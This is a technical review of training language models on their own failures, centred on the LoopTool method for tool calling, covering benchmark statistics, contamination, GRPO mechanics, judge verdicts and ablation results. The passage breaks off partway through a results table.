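# Using a model's own failures to direct training data: greedy capability probing compared with static benchmarks

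## Static benchmarks, probes and training data chosen from failures

A large language model learns from a large amount of writing to predict the next token, or small piece of text, and generates text one token at a time. Its developers then usually train it further on examples of the work they want from it, such as solved mathematics problems or requests paired with the right call to an outside program like a calendar or database (tool calling). They can assemble a large set of examples at the start and train on all of it, or they can test the model first and select or write examples based on what it gets wrong. Failure-directed training data consists of examples added to the training set because the current model failed on them or on similar ones.

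Greedy capability probing is one way to find a model's failures. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) introduced it for tool calling in *LoopTool*. They ran a model over its own training examples and built the next training set largely from those the model got wrong or answered with low confidence. Other groups look for failures in published test results, or have a second program write questions until the model fails. A probe is a question or task used to find out what a model can and cannot do. Probing differs from static benchmarks, the usual way to test language models, but developers who train on failures still need benchmarks to show that the training worked.

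### What a benchmark score estimates

A static benchmark uses the same test items and scoring for every model and does not change them in response to a model's answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and treats each one as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Each item earns 1 or 0, and the score is the average.

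That average can estimate two different quantities. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on exactly these items, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates are often close, but generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it also depends on which items the test-makers happened to pick. The evidence that two models differ can therefore be strong for the benchmark itself but weak for similar questions. For a model that gets 89.5% of 1,000 items right, the usual standard error is √(0.895 × 0.105 / 1,000), or about one percentage point, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 87.6% to 91.4%. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical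 tests to compare results.

Generalized accuracy, too, applies only to questions of the same kind. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models did so correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked to produce an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed in 40% of cases. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are out of date, but the reasoning behind the experiment still applies. A high exam score is good evidence of how a model would do on more questions from the same exam, but inferring any other ability from it requires an extra assumption.

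Static benchmarks keep their items fixed so that models can be compared. As Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, changing the mix or difficulty of the items changes a model's percent correct even when its ability stays the same. If one model scores 80% on one set of questions and another scores 85% on a different set, the two scores don't show which model is better.

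Item response theory, borrowed from human examinations, is an exception. It uses the answers of many earlier test-takers to estimate how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability that a model of ability θ answers an item correctly as logistic(a(θ − b)), where b is the item's difficulty and a its power to discriminate. Two models can then be compared on one scale even if they answer different items, because the ability estimate accounts for the differences between those items. Li and colleagues estimated ability on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark from which they kept 5,600 items, using about 41 items per model, with an average error of 0.157 on a scale from roughly −3 to 3. But the calibration relied on thousands of models that had already answered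 the whole item bank. A new question written to expose one model's weakness has no earlier answers to calibrate it, and a raw failure rate on such questions is not a sound basis for ranking models.

### Saturation and contamination

Static benchmarks can also stop distinguishing the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models approach the highest observed score and the differences between them fall within statistical noise. They measure saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means the top models are indistinguishable. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

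That count depends a good deal on how the standard error is calculated. To stop very large tests from dominating, the paper uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. For a 1,000-item benchmark on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, this gives an index of 0.94, classed as very high saturation. Counting all 1,000 items in full gives 0.13, classed as low. In the paper's own sensitivity check, the ordering of the benchmarks hardly changes between the two settings, but only 18.3% of them stay in the same class. It seems safe to say that saturation is common and that some benchmarks are much more saturated than others, but the figure of "nearly half" is less certain.

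Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and combines the results into an index, revised one of the index's component tests, AA-Omniscience, in October 2026. It removed saturated questions and questions from the public set, and wrote new ones. After the revision, 60% of the index relies on private test sets or held-out answers. Keeping test material private helps prevent leaks, but it is less clear whether it slows saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though they examined only four private ones.

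Contamination is a separate problem, in which test items or their answers enter a model's training data, so a correct answer may reflect exposure rather than skill. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from public software projects, was for a time the standard test of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three reproduced the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so for one task from its identification number alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its audit shows that every model it tested had been exposed to some of the tasks, and gives some evidence that exposure helped, but does not estimate how many points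 it added to the scores.

### Scoring, diagnosis and training

A benchmark run records which items a model got right and which it got wrong. A developer can average these results into a score, or sort them by topic or type of mistake to diagnose the model's weaknesses. The developer can also train the model on the items it failed, or on new examples patterned after them.

An average score hides which skills a model is weak in. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the questions on combinations and arrangements right, and 49.1% of those on geometric relationships that call for trigonometry. An invented test shows how averaging hides such a difference. Suppose 900 of its items need skill A and 100 need skill B.

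| | Items | Accuracy | Correct | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 900 | 95% | 855 | 45 |
| Skill B | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Whole test | 1,000 | 89.5% | 895 | 105 |

Skill B makes up a tenth of the test but accounts for 60 of the 105 failures, or 57%. The overall score of 89.5% does not show this. A second model with 90% on A and 85% on B would also get 895 items right and tie with the first on a leaderboard, but for anyone who needed skill B, the second model would be useful and the first close to useless.

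The 89.5% also depends on the test-makers' choice to write 900 items for one skill and 100 for the other. If they had written 500 for each, the first model would have scored 67.5%.

The developer now suspects B, but with only 100 items, the 95% interval around the 40% score runs from about 30% to 50%. So the developer writes a probe of 400 new questions, all on B. If the model again gets 40% right, the interval shrinks to about 35% to 45%. More usefully, 400 questions are enough to divide by kind of problem. The model might get 70% right on 200 questions of one kind and 10% right on 200 of another. The weakness is then much narrower than "skill B", and the developer has a far better idea of which training examples to write.

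The model failed 60% of that probe because the probe targeted the questions it tends to fail. The figure is not its overall failure rate, and it doesn't show that the model has become worse since the benchmark put its failures at 10.5%. The same model would fail 54.5% of a probe with 90% of its questions on B and 10% on A. A developer who knows the mix can weight the two skills back to their shares in the original test. This is harder with an automated search, which picks each question based on earlier failures. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind. When it started from questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 38% of the probes and the small model Llama 3.1 8B failed 86%. These percentages measure how often the search found failures, not the models' error rates on MMLU.

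The benchmark score can hide an improvement. Suppose training on B-type examples raises accuracy on B from 40% to 70%. The benchmark score rises by only three points, to 92.5%. If the same training lowers accuracy on A by three points, which is easy to overlook, the score ends at 89.8%, almost where it started, despite an important improvement on B and real damage to A.

### How models answer and how they learn

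At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which gives one answer per prompt. Sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, or an adjusted version of them, so repeated attempts can differ. The pass rate is the share of sampled attempts at one task that succeed, so 16 successes in 64 attempts is a pass rate of 25%.

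One greedy answer and a pass rate over sampled answers can give quite different results on the same task. If a question has a one-token answer, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 45% and one wrong token 55%, greedy decoding fails every time, while sampling succeeds in 45% of attempts. If the correct token's probability rises to 55% and the wrong token's falls to 45%, greedy decoding succeeds every time, but a user whose software samples would still see a wrong answer in 45% of attempts. A greedy test takes little compute, but by itself it cannot show how close a failure was to success or how secure a success was.

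Perplexity measures how uncertain a model was about the tokens of an output. It equals the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If the model gave each token it produced a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1; at 0.5 it is 2. Higher values mean lower confidence, but perplexity is not a reliable sign of error. A model can be confidently wrong, and a correct answer can have high perplexity if many other wordings would be equally good.

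Two training methods are common in this field. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt and a reference answer, and trains it to make that answer more probable. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards automatically checks the model's own attempts and makes the successful ones more probable. LoopTool, for example, gives a tool call a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Some versions of reinforcement learning compare several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing from a task if all the attempts succeed or all fail. If the reference is wrong, supervised fine-tuning teaches the mistake, and reinforcement learning fails to reward a correct answer.

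### Two things called static

Researchers apply the word "static" to both tests and training data, which causes some confusion. Hofmann and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues, use it for evaluations whose items someone chose before seeing how the model being tested behaves. Zhang and colleagues use it for training pipelines in which developers generate all the examples in advance. They object that these pipelines devote training effort to cases the model has already mastered, while harder ones stay rare.

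A developer can object to fixed training sets, which may waste computation, without objecting to fixed tests, or the reverse. Fixed tests have the drawbacks described above, but their scores are comparable because the tests don't change. LoopTool uses a changing training set but reports its results on two fixed tests, BFCL-v3 and ACEBench. EvalTree uses results from an ordinary static benchmark to decide what new training data to generate. Evidence that changing the training data helps is therefore not evidence against static benchmarks, and it usually comes from them.

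### Questions for every system that trains on failures

Probes may come from the model's own training examples, an existing benchmark, a second model, or a search. The source limits what a developer can find. A developer who uses only training examples will miss weaknesses that those examples don't test, and one who runs an unconstrained search may collect failures that no user would encounter.

How a system decides that an answer is a failure matters more for training than for scoring, because label errors (wrong reference answers or faulty checks) pile up among the apparent failures. OpenAI took 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the problem description had material flaws, and many of the tests rejected working code. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench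 Pro, on which the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Training on the "failures" from either set without checking them would, in many cases, have taught the model to satisfy a faulty test.

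Systems differ in what they generate from a failure. Some reuse the failed example, perhaps with a corrected answer. Others write variations on it, or describe the failures in plain language and write new examples from the description. A close variation is more likely to address the particular fault, but also more likely to resemble a test item.

At the least, the items that guided the training must not also supply the final score, so Zeng and colleagues keep a profiling set for finding weaknesses apart from a test set. Holding out items from the same benchmark may still not be enough. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained the model Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model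 had not seen in any form. Accuracy stayed flat on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, though Olmo 3 was already close to guessing there and a small real gain might not have shown. In a further experiment, reworded items made up only 4 in every 10,000 training examples, and scores on untouched MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points. A model trained on variations of benchmark failures could likewise get better at one test's style of question and at little else. A convincing result therefore needs a second benchmark for the same skill, written by other people, some check on the skills that were fine before, and a comparison model that had the same amount of extra training on examples chosen without regard to failure.

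## LoopTool: how greedy capability probing chooses the next training set

LoopTool trains Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in four rounds. In each round, the system trains the model on 18,304 examples, then collects one greedy answer to each and compares it with the reference. Zhang and colleagues call this testing step greedy capability probing, where "greedy" refers to the decoding, not to how the system picks examples. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reviews the answers that differ from the references and writes new examples for the next round, patterned on the errors.

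### The seed examples and the reward

To generate their first examples automatically, Zhang and colleagues collected real programming interfaces from public sources and had a language model invent others. Each invented interface combined a topic, such as flight booking, with formal requirements, such as the number and type of parameters. Language models then acted out conversations in four roles: a planner outlined the conversation, a user made requests, an assistant chose tools and filled in the arguments, and a simulated tool returned results. Software checked the form of each call, and Qwen3-32B checked whether the call suited the request. The conversations that passed both checks form the seed set, which contains about 28,000 tool calls. The training set for round one consists of 18,304 examples from the seed set.

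Each example consists of the available tools, the conversation so far and a reference call that answers the user's latest request. The model writes some reasoning and then its own call. The call gets a reward of 1 if its function name and all its argument values match the reference, and 0 otherwise. The comparison uses the parsed call, so spacing and layout don't matter. But if the reference has "New York" and the model writes "New York City", the reward is 0.

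### When a training example has no effect

LoopTool trains with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that scores each sampled answer against the others in its group. For every example it samples 12 answers at a temperature of 1.0, which means that it draws tokens according to the model's own unadjusted probabilities. Each answer i has a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

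Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 12 rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, and a larger advantage means a stronger push.

Suppose 6 of the 12 answers are correct. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each wrong answer has −1. If only 1 of the 12 is correct, the mean is 1/12, or 0.083, and the standard deviation is √(1/12 × 11/12), or 0.276. The correct answer then has an advantage of 0.917 / 0.276 = +3.32, and each of the 11 wrong answers has −0.083 / 0.276 = −0.30.

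| Correct answers out of 12 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.32 | −0.30 |
| 6 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 11 | +0.30 | −3.32 |
| 12 | 0 | – |

A lone success thus gets more than three times the weight of a success in an evenly split group. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), a paper on choosing training prompts, lists this amplification of rare successes among the known effects of GRPO's normalization.

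With 0 or 12 correct answers, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula becomes zero divided by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard GRPO implementations in setting the advantage to 0. Many versions of GRPO also have a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in all of 512 attempts or in none. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates. LoopTool sets the weight of this penalty to zero, so an example with 0 or 12 correct answers does not change the model, although sampling its answers takes as much computation as for any other example.

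An example with a true pass rate of p produces a mixed group with probability 1 − p¹² − (1 − p)¹². That probability is nearly 100% at a pass rate of 50%, but falls to 46% at pass rates of 95% or 5%, and to 11% at 99% or 1%. So very easy and very hard examples are usually wasted, though a very hard one has a large effect when an attempt does succeed.

The waste can be large. When Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on tool calls with GRPO in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, only about 20% of the prompts produced mixed rewards. Zhang and colleagues designed probing to reduce this waste.

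Greedy probing addresses only part of this problem, because it sorts examples into right and wrong, while GRPO needs examples that the model sometimes gets right. The probe counts an example that the model never gets right as a failure, and LoopTool puts it back into the training set. New examples written from that failure may be easy enough for the model to learn from, but LoopTool doesn't check this before training.

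### The judge's four verdicts

If the model's greedy call matches the reference, LoopTool provisionally treats the example as mastered. If not, Qwen3-32B receives the tools, the conversation and the two calls, labelled "Response 1" and "Response 2". It returns one of four verdicts: the model's call is wrong, the reference is wrong, both are correct, or both are wrong. It also briefly explains the error and the right approach. Zhang and colleagues call this step judgement-guided label verification.

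In one example from the LoopTool paper, a user asked how the euro's exchange rate against the dollar changed during 2020. The reference call used the dollar as the base currency and the euro as the quoted currency, while the model's call reversed them. Qwen3-32B judged the reference wrong because it measured the dollar's movement instead of the euro's. LoopTool then replaced the reference with the model's call.

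LoopTool asks a language model to choose between two existing answers, whereas other methods ask it to write a corrected one. Zhang and colleagues consider choosing easier, and they expect the model being trained to supply better alternatives as it improves. The drawback is that one of the two answers has to be correct. When both are wrong, LoopTool discards the example, even though it contains a request that the model being trained could not handle.

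These are the verdicts after round one:

| Verdict | Examples | Share | What LoopTool does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 14,899 | 81.4% | Keeps some with high perplexity |
| Both wrong | 1,486 | 8.1% | Discards them |
| Model wrong | 1,152 | 6.3% | Keeps them for retraining |
| Reference wrong | 767 | 4.2% | Keeps them with the model's call as the reference |

The four counts add up to all 18,304 examples, so the "both correct" group must include calls that matched the reference exactly and calls that differed from it but were acceptable. The paper has no separate figure for the second kind, so the total number of mismatches is unknown.

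In the other 3,405 examples, at least one call was wrong. The model was wrong and the reference right in only 1,152 of them (34%). In 767 (23%), the model was right and the reference wrong, so GRPO had been giving the model a reward of 0 for a correct answer. In the remaining 1,486 (44%), both were wrong. A developer who treated every mismatch as a model failure and trained on the existing references would have used a wrong reference in 2,253 cases, about two thirds of the total.

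These 2,253 references, 12.3% of the training set, had all passed an earlier check by Qwen3-32B, the same model that now judged them wrong, which is a little worrying. A second answer may make an error easier to notice, or Qwen3-32B's verdicts may be unstable. Human verdicts on a few hundred examples would help decide between these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report none.

LoopTool compares Qwen3-32B with OpenAI's GPT-4o as judges and reports a consistency rate of 97.3% for the first round. This rate probably overstates their agreement on difficult cases, because most of the 18,304 examples are easy to agree on. If the rate is the share of examples that received the same verdict from both judges, they disagreed on about 490. If all of those were among the 3,405 difficult cases, the judges disagreed on roughly one difficult case in seven. Two language models can also make the same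 mistake, so the comparison supports using the cheaper judge in place of GPT-4o but is much weaker evidence that either is right.

The judge's explanations can be wrong even when its verdict is right. In another of the paper's examples, the user's requests included the number 1456 spelled out in French and a list of spell-check rule sets for Dutch. The model handled the Dutch request correctly, but for the French one it called the tool that lists rule sets instead of the one that spells out numbers. Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the model was wrong, but its explanation was that the model had requested French rule sets instead of Dutch ones. This matters because the explanation goes into the instructions for writing new examples.

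### Four new examples from each error

LoopTool combines the 1,152 model errors and the 767 corrected references into 1,919 error seeds, which it uses to generate new examples. For each seed, Qwen3-32B receives the tools, the conversation, the correct call, the wrong call and the judge's explanation, then writes four new examples that keep the original's difficulty but change the situation and details. Zhang and colleagues call this error-driven data expansion. The new examples go through the same two checks as the seed set.

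In one case, a user asked to log in to a support system and then see all the tickets they had created. The model only logged in. The new example has a different username and password, and asks for the tickets marked "open". Its reference contains the login, followed by a request for tickets with that status. The new example therefore still requires the second call, which the model had left out, and adds a status filter.

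Four examples for each of 1,919 seeds would make 7,676, but round two contains 6,566 (86%). The others either failed the checks or were left out because Zhang and colleagues keep every training set at 18,304 examples.

They fill the rest of the set with high-perplexity examples from the round just finished and with seed examples that the model has not yet trained on. As a formula, the next set is

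Dⱼ₊₁ = error seeds ∪ generated examples ∪ high-perplexity examples ∪ unused seed examples

and the mix changes from round to round:

| Source of examples | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error seeds | 1,919 | 3,386 | 3,731 |
| Generated from error seeds | 6,566 | 8,066 | 8,169 |
| High perplexity | 4,187 | 4,036 | 4,996 |
| Unused seed examples | 5,632 | 2,816 | 1,408 |
| Total | 18,304 | 18,304 | 18,304 |

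Error seeds and the examples generated from them make up 46% of the training set in round two and 65% in round four. The other examples are there partly to keep the model from forgetting what it could already do. LoopTool picks unused seed examples at random, without first testing whether the model can answer them. It picks half as many each round, and by round four it has used 28,160 of them, about the whole seed set.

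Zhang and colleagues describe the error seeds as verified failures, but that is inaccurate for 767 of the 1,919 seeds in round two (40%). On those examples the model's greedy answer was correct, and the reference was corrected to match it. Qwen3-32B then receives the old reference as the "wrong call" and writes new examples about a mistake that the model did not make. These seeds may still be useful. GRPO had been rewarding the wrong call on them, so some retraining may undo damage, and a request that misled the model that wrote the reference is probably confusing enough to be worth practising. The share of corrected references among the seeds falls to 33% in round three and 27% in round four.

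### Probing examples the model has just trained on

LoopTool probes the model on the examples just used to train it. By then GRPO has gone through each example twice, sampling 24 answers to it in all and rewarding those that matched the reference. A correct greedy answer may therefore mean the model can handle requests of this kind, or only that it has learned the answer to this one.

I would be a mistake to assume that the model memorised most of them.

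GRPO only rewards answers the model produced itself and never shows it the reference answer, so rote learning is probably slower than in supervised fine-tuning. LoopTool does not measure rote learning, although nearly 10,000 seed examples remained unused after round one. A greedy probe of those examples would have shown how much worse the model did on requests it had not trained on.

Failures are better evidence than successes here. If the model still gets an example wrong after 24 attempts with feedback, and the reference is right, the model probably has a weakness. But wrong references also cause persistent failures, which helps explain why so many wrong references turned up among the mismatches.

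The probe can't detect a wrong reference that the model has learned to reproduce. The two calls match, so the example counts as mastered and the judge never receives it. In the 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues wrote that a match counts as mastered "under the assumption that its label is correct". The 2026 version leaves out this phrase, but the method still depends on the assumption.

### One greedy answer compared with many sampled ones

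LoopTool probes the model with greedy decoding, but GRPO learns from sampled answers. Unless an example has high perplexity, LoopTool can therefore drop it even if the model still fails it in 5 of 12 sampled attempts, which would make it very useful for training.

Greedy and sampled answers usually get similar scores when averaged over a whole benchmark. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) compared greedy decoding with 50 sampled answers per question for four models on four benchmarks. The scores differed by zero to about four points, with greedy decoding sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Llama 3.1 8B did better with greedy decoding on IFEval, a test of following instructions (74.5% against 71.1%), but better with sampling on the reasoning benchmark MuSR (29.0% against 24.8%). *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports six such comparisons for Qwen2.5 models on mathematics.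 Greedy decoding did better in three and worse in three, and only one difference, of 5.7 points, was statistically significant.

But LoopTool has to classify individual examples, and similar averages don't guarantee that the same questions were answered correctly. Zhang, Cai and Chen also measured the pass rate of each question. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, most pass rates were close to 0 or 1, so a single answer is a fair guide to whether the model can solve a question. On the three harder benchmarks, many pass rates were in between, so a single answer is much less reliable.

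Sometimes even the average scores under greedy decoding and sampling are far apart. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a coding agent that searches for the files relevant to a task. It found the right files at a rate of 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 with a single sampled answer. The agent committed to a result in 21% of cases under greedy decoding and 72% under sampling. A developer who relied on the greedy result would have concluded that the agent was bad at finding files, when its main problem was that it did not report them.

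Some of LoopTool's greedy failures could be caused by the decoding method. Its model reasons before each call. Qwen, the developer of the base model, advises users never to combine greedy decoding with the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering, because this can cause worse performance and endless repetition. *Light-R1* (2025) likewise reports that models with long reasoning generally do better with sampling. LoopTool's training limits responses to 1,024 tokens, which may have removed the problem.

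A single failure can also miss other ways the model gets a task wrong. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) tests code models on unfamiliar programming interfaces, a task close to tool calling. Sampling gave lower pass rates than greedy decoding but did not change the ranking of the test conditions. Of the tasks where at least one of five sampled answers failed, 38% to 53% showed more than one type of failure. LoopTool bases its four new examples on whichever error appears in the greedy answer.

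Repeated sampling can also be unreliable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied how reliably pass rates identify hard prompts, defined as those a model solves at most 10% of the time. They measured agreement between two selections by dividing the number of prompts in both by the number in either. Two selections for the same model would agree at 0.63 with 8 attempts per prompt and at 0.73 with 16. Agreement of 0.90 would take about 242 attempts. Of 218 prompts that had been set aside for producing no correct answer in training, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts. These figures come from one very small model on mathematics problems, but they are a reason not to treat 0 out of 12 as proof that a model can't do something.

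A greedy probe gives much more repeatable results, but *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports some variation even at a temperature of zero, because of rounding in the graphics processors. If the greedy answer is unrepresentative, a repeatable probe gives the same misleading result each time. Noise in the selection doesn't necessarily harm training, however. Chakma and colleagues compared two selection rules, one of which removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other 27.6%. The resulting models differed by less than one point, although the experiment was too small to measure a difference of that size reliably.

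Saving compute is a weak reason to use only one answer. In round one, the greedy probe took 1.05 GPU-hours and the GRPO training took 172. Sampling twelve answers per example would take perhaps 13 GPU-hours, less than 8% of what training took. LoopTool could also reuse the 12 answers per example already sampled in the second pass of training, although slightly earlier versions of the model produced them.

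Liu and colleagues use training answers in this way. They found that when all of a prompt's sampled answers were correct in one pass through the data, they were usually all correct in the next pass too. During most of training, the probability of this was above 0.8 for single requests and above 0.9 for longer conversations. They therefore skip such prompts for a time. Combined with an update step that uses less compute, this made training 1.7 times as fast for single requests and 2.6 times as fast for conversations, at comparable accuracy.

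Sampled answers could also help find wrong reference answers. Zhang, Cai and Chen picked out 18 GSM8K questions on which a model's answers mostly agreed with one another but almost never with the reference. They checked these questions by hand and found that 44% were mislabelled or ambiguous. This method is far from perfect, but it doesn't rely on a judge model and would be a useful second check on LoopTool's verdicts.

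### What high perplexity shows

LoopTool uses perplexity to decide which of the correctly answered examples to keep. For an output of L tokens o₁ to o_L, given the tools T and the conversation c, it calculates

PPL = exp( −(1/L) Σ log p(oᵢ | T, c, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all L tokens. Zhang and colleagues reason that high perplexity places an example near the model's "decision boundary", where a small change could turn a right answer into a wrong one. They do not test this by comparing perplexity with pass rates, and they give no threshold for what counts as high.

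LoopTool's measure may mostly reflect how predictable the model's reasoning is, because it computes perplexity over the whole output, which includes the reasoning as well as the call. Suppose the reasoning takes 300 tokens and the call 40, and the model gives two values for one argument a probability of 0.5 each. Compared with complete certainty about that token, this multiplies the perplexity of the whole output by exp(0.693 / 340), an increase of about 0.2%. Slightly more varied wording in the reasoning would have a much larger effect, and Liu and colleagues found that their model was far less certain about its reasoning tokens than about its tool calls. Measuring perplexity over the call alone would suit the method better.

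Other evidence for a link between perplexity and difficulty is weak. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) compares the perplexity of mathematics prompts with pass rates over 16 attempts. The rank correlations were between −0.17 and −0.23, so less predictable prompts were only slightly harder. LoopTool measures the perplexity of the answer rather than the question, and that could be more strongly related to difficulty. However, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives theoretical reasons to be cautious about the perplexity of answers too. Replacing LoopTool's high-perplexity examples with randomly chosen correct ones lowered the round-two benchmark score by 0.7 points, which is evidence that the high-perplexity examples are useful for training, but not that they lie near a decision boundary.

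It is also unclear which examples are eligible. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues keep a high-perplexity example even if the model's call differed from the reference, as long as the judge found both correct. In their pseudocode, they keep only exact matches.

The choice affects what the model learns. Suppose the reference leaves out an optional argument and the model includes it with its default value. Both calls do the same thing, but the model's call scores 0 under a strict comparison. If the example stays in the training set and some of the 12 sampled answers leave the argument out, GRPO will push the model towards the reference's style and away from an equally good answer. If all 12 include it, the example has no effect. Discarding these cases avoids both outcomes. Because the published count of 14,899 combines them with the exact matches, readers can't tell from the paper how many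 examples the discrepancy affects.

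## LoopTool: what the tests and controls show

Over four rounds of LoopTool training, Qwen3-8B's score on BFCL-v3 rose from 65.19% to 74.93%. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the model for four rounds with reinforcement learning on only the seed examples, without probing, it reached 73.26%. Most of the gain therefore comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. Using the model's failures to direct the training data adds about 1.5 to 2 points, which is close to the smallest difference that one run on this benchmark can detect.

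### Scores before and after training

BFCL-v3 is the third version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a static benchmark of tool calling. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe building it from functions and requests that experts selected or users contributed. The single-turn items are divided into a "live" group, which users contributed, and a "non-live" group. To score single-turn items, the software parses the model's call and compares it with the expected one. In multi-turn items, the model works through a conversation with a simulated system, and the software checks the system's state after each turn. Other items test whether the model makes a call when a tool is relevant and refrains when none is.

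| Score on BFCL-v3 (%) | Qwen3-8B | After LoopTool | Change | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live | 87.06 | 89.52 | +2.46 | 88.90 |
| Live | 78.50 | 84.72 | +6.22 | 77.83 |
| Multi-turn | 31.25 | 50.88 | +19.63 | 43.12 |
| Relevance | 77.78 | 61.11 | −16.67 | 72.22 |
| Irrelevance | 78.74 | 87.67 | +8.93 | 75.79 |
| Overall | 65.19 | 74.93 | +9.74 | 69.25 |

Zhang and colleagues measured the starting score of 65.19% themselves. Qwen3-8B scored 66.34% on the public leaderboard, and the paper calculates its headline gain of 8.59 points from that figure. Their own measurement is the better baseline because it comes from the same set-up as the later scores.

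The overall score is within half a point of a plain average of the non-live, live and multi-turn scores, so the multi-turn category accounts for about 6.5 of the 9.7 points gained. The non-live category, where the model was already strong, accounts for less than one point.

LoopTool's model also finished 5.7 points above Qwen3-32B, the larger model that wrote and judged its training data. GRPO doesn't train a model to imitate its data generator, and Qwen3-32B did not receive this training, which makes the result less surprising. The smaller model overtook Qwen3-32B without the loop, scoring 71.20% after round one, before LoopTool had probed anything.

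On ACEBench, a second tool-calling benchmark, the model's overall score rose from 67.1% to 73.4% after training, slightly above Qwen3-32B's 72.2%. ACEBench includes ordinary requests, requests with missing or faulty information, and longer tasks in which GPT-4o plays the user. On the longer tasks, the model's score rose from 34.2% to 43.3%, still below Qwen3-32B's 46.7%. The gains on ACEBench make it less likely that the model merely learned patterns specific to BFCL-v3. But Zhang and colleagues ran their control experiments only on BFCL-v3, so we can't tell how much of the ACEBench gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from the choice of data.

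The same applies to the test on another model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 49.72% to 61.00% on BFCL-v3 in three rounds, with Qwen3-32B again as generator and judge. Only 4.3 of the 11.3 points came in round one, so the later rounds, which used failure-directed data, contributed more than they did for Qwen. This is encouraging, but without a Llama model trained only on seed examples, we can't tell how much of the later gain would have come from further training alone.

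Smaller Qwen models improved less from round one to round two. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters gained 0.9 and 0.8 points, while those with 4 and 8 billion gained 1.7 and 1.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to larger models finding correct calls sooner during sampling, which fits the way GRPO works. Only the 8-billion-parameter model has a comparison run, which gained 1.0 point in round two from the seed examples alone.

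### Separating the loop from the training

Zhang and colleagues trained four comparison models from Qwen3-8B that differed from LoopTool only in their training data. Each had as many rounds and gradient updates as LoopTool, started each round from the previous checkpoint and reset the optimizer in the same way.

| Training data | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | LoopTool's lead in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
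| LoopTool | 73.00 | 74.34 | 74.93 | – |
| New examples written from randomly chosen seeds | 72.35 | 73.10 | 73.45 | 1.48 |
| Seed examples only | 72.18 | 73.45 | 73.26 | 1.67 |
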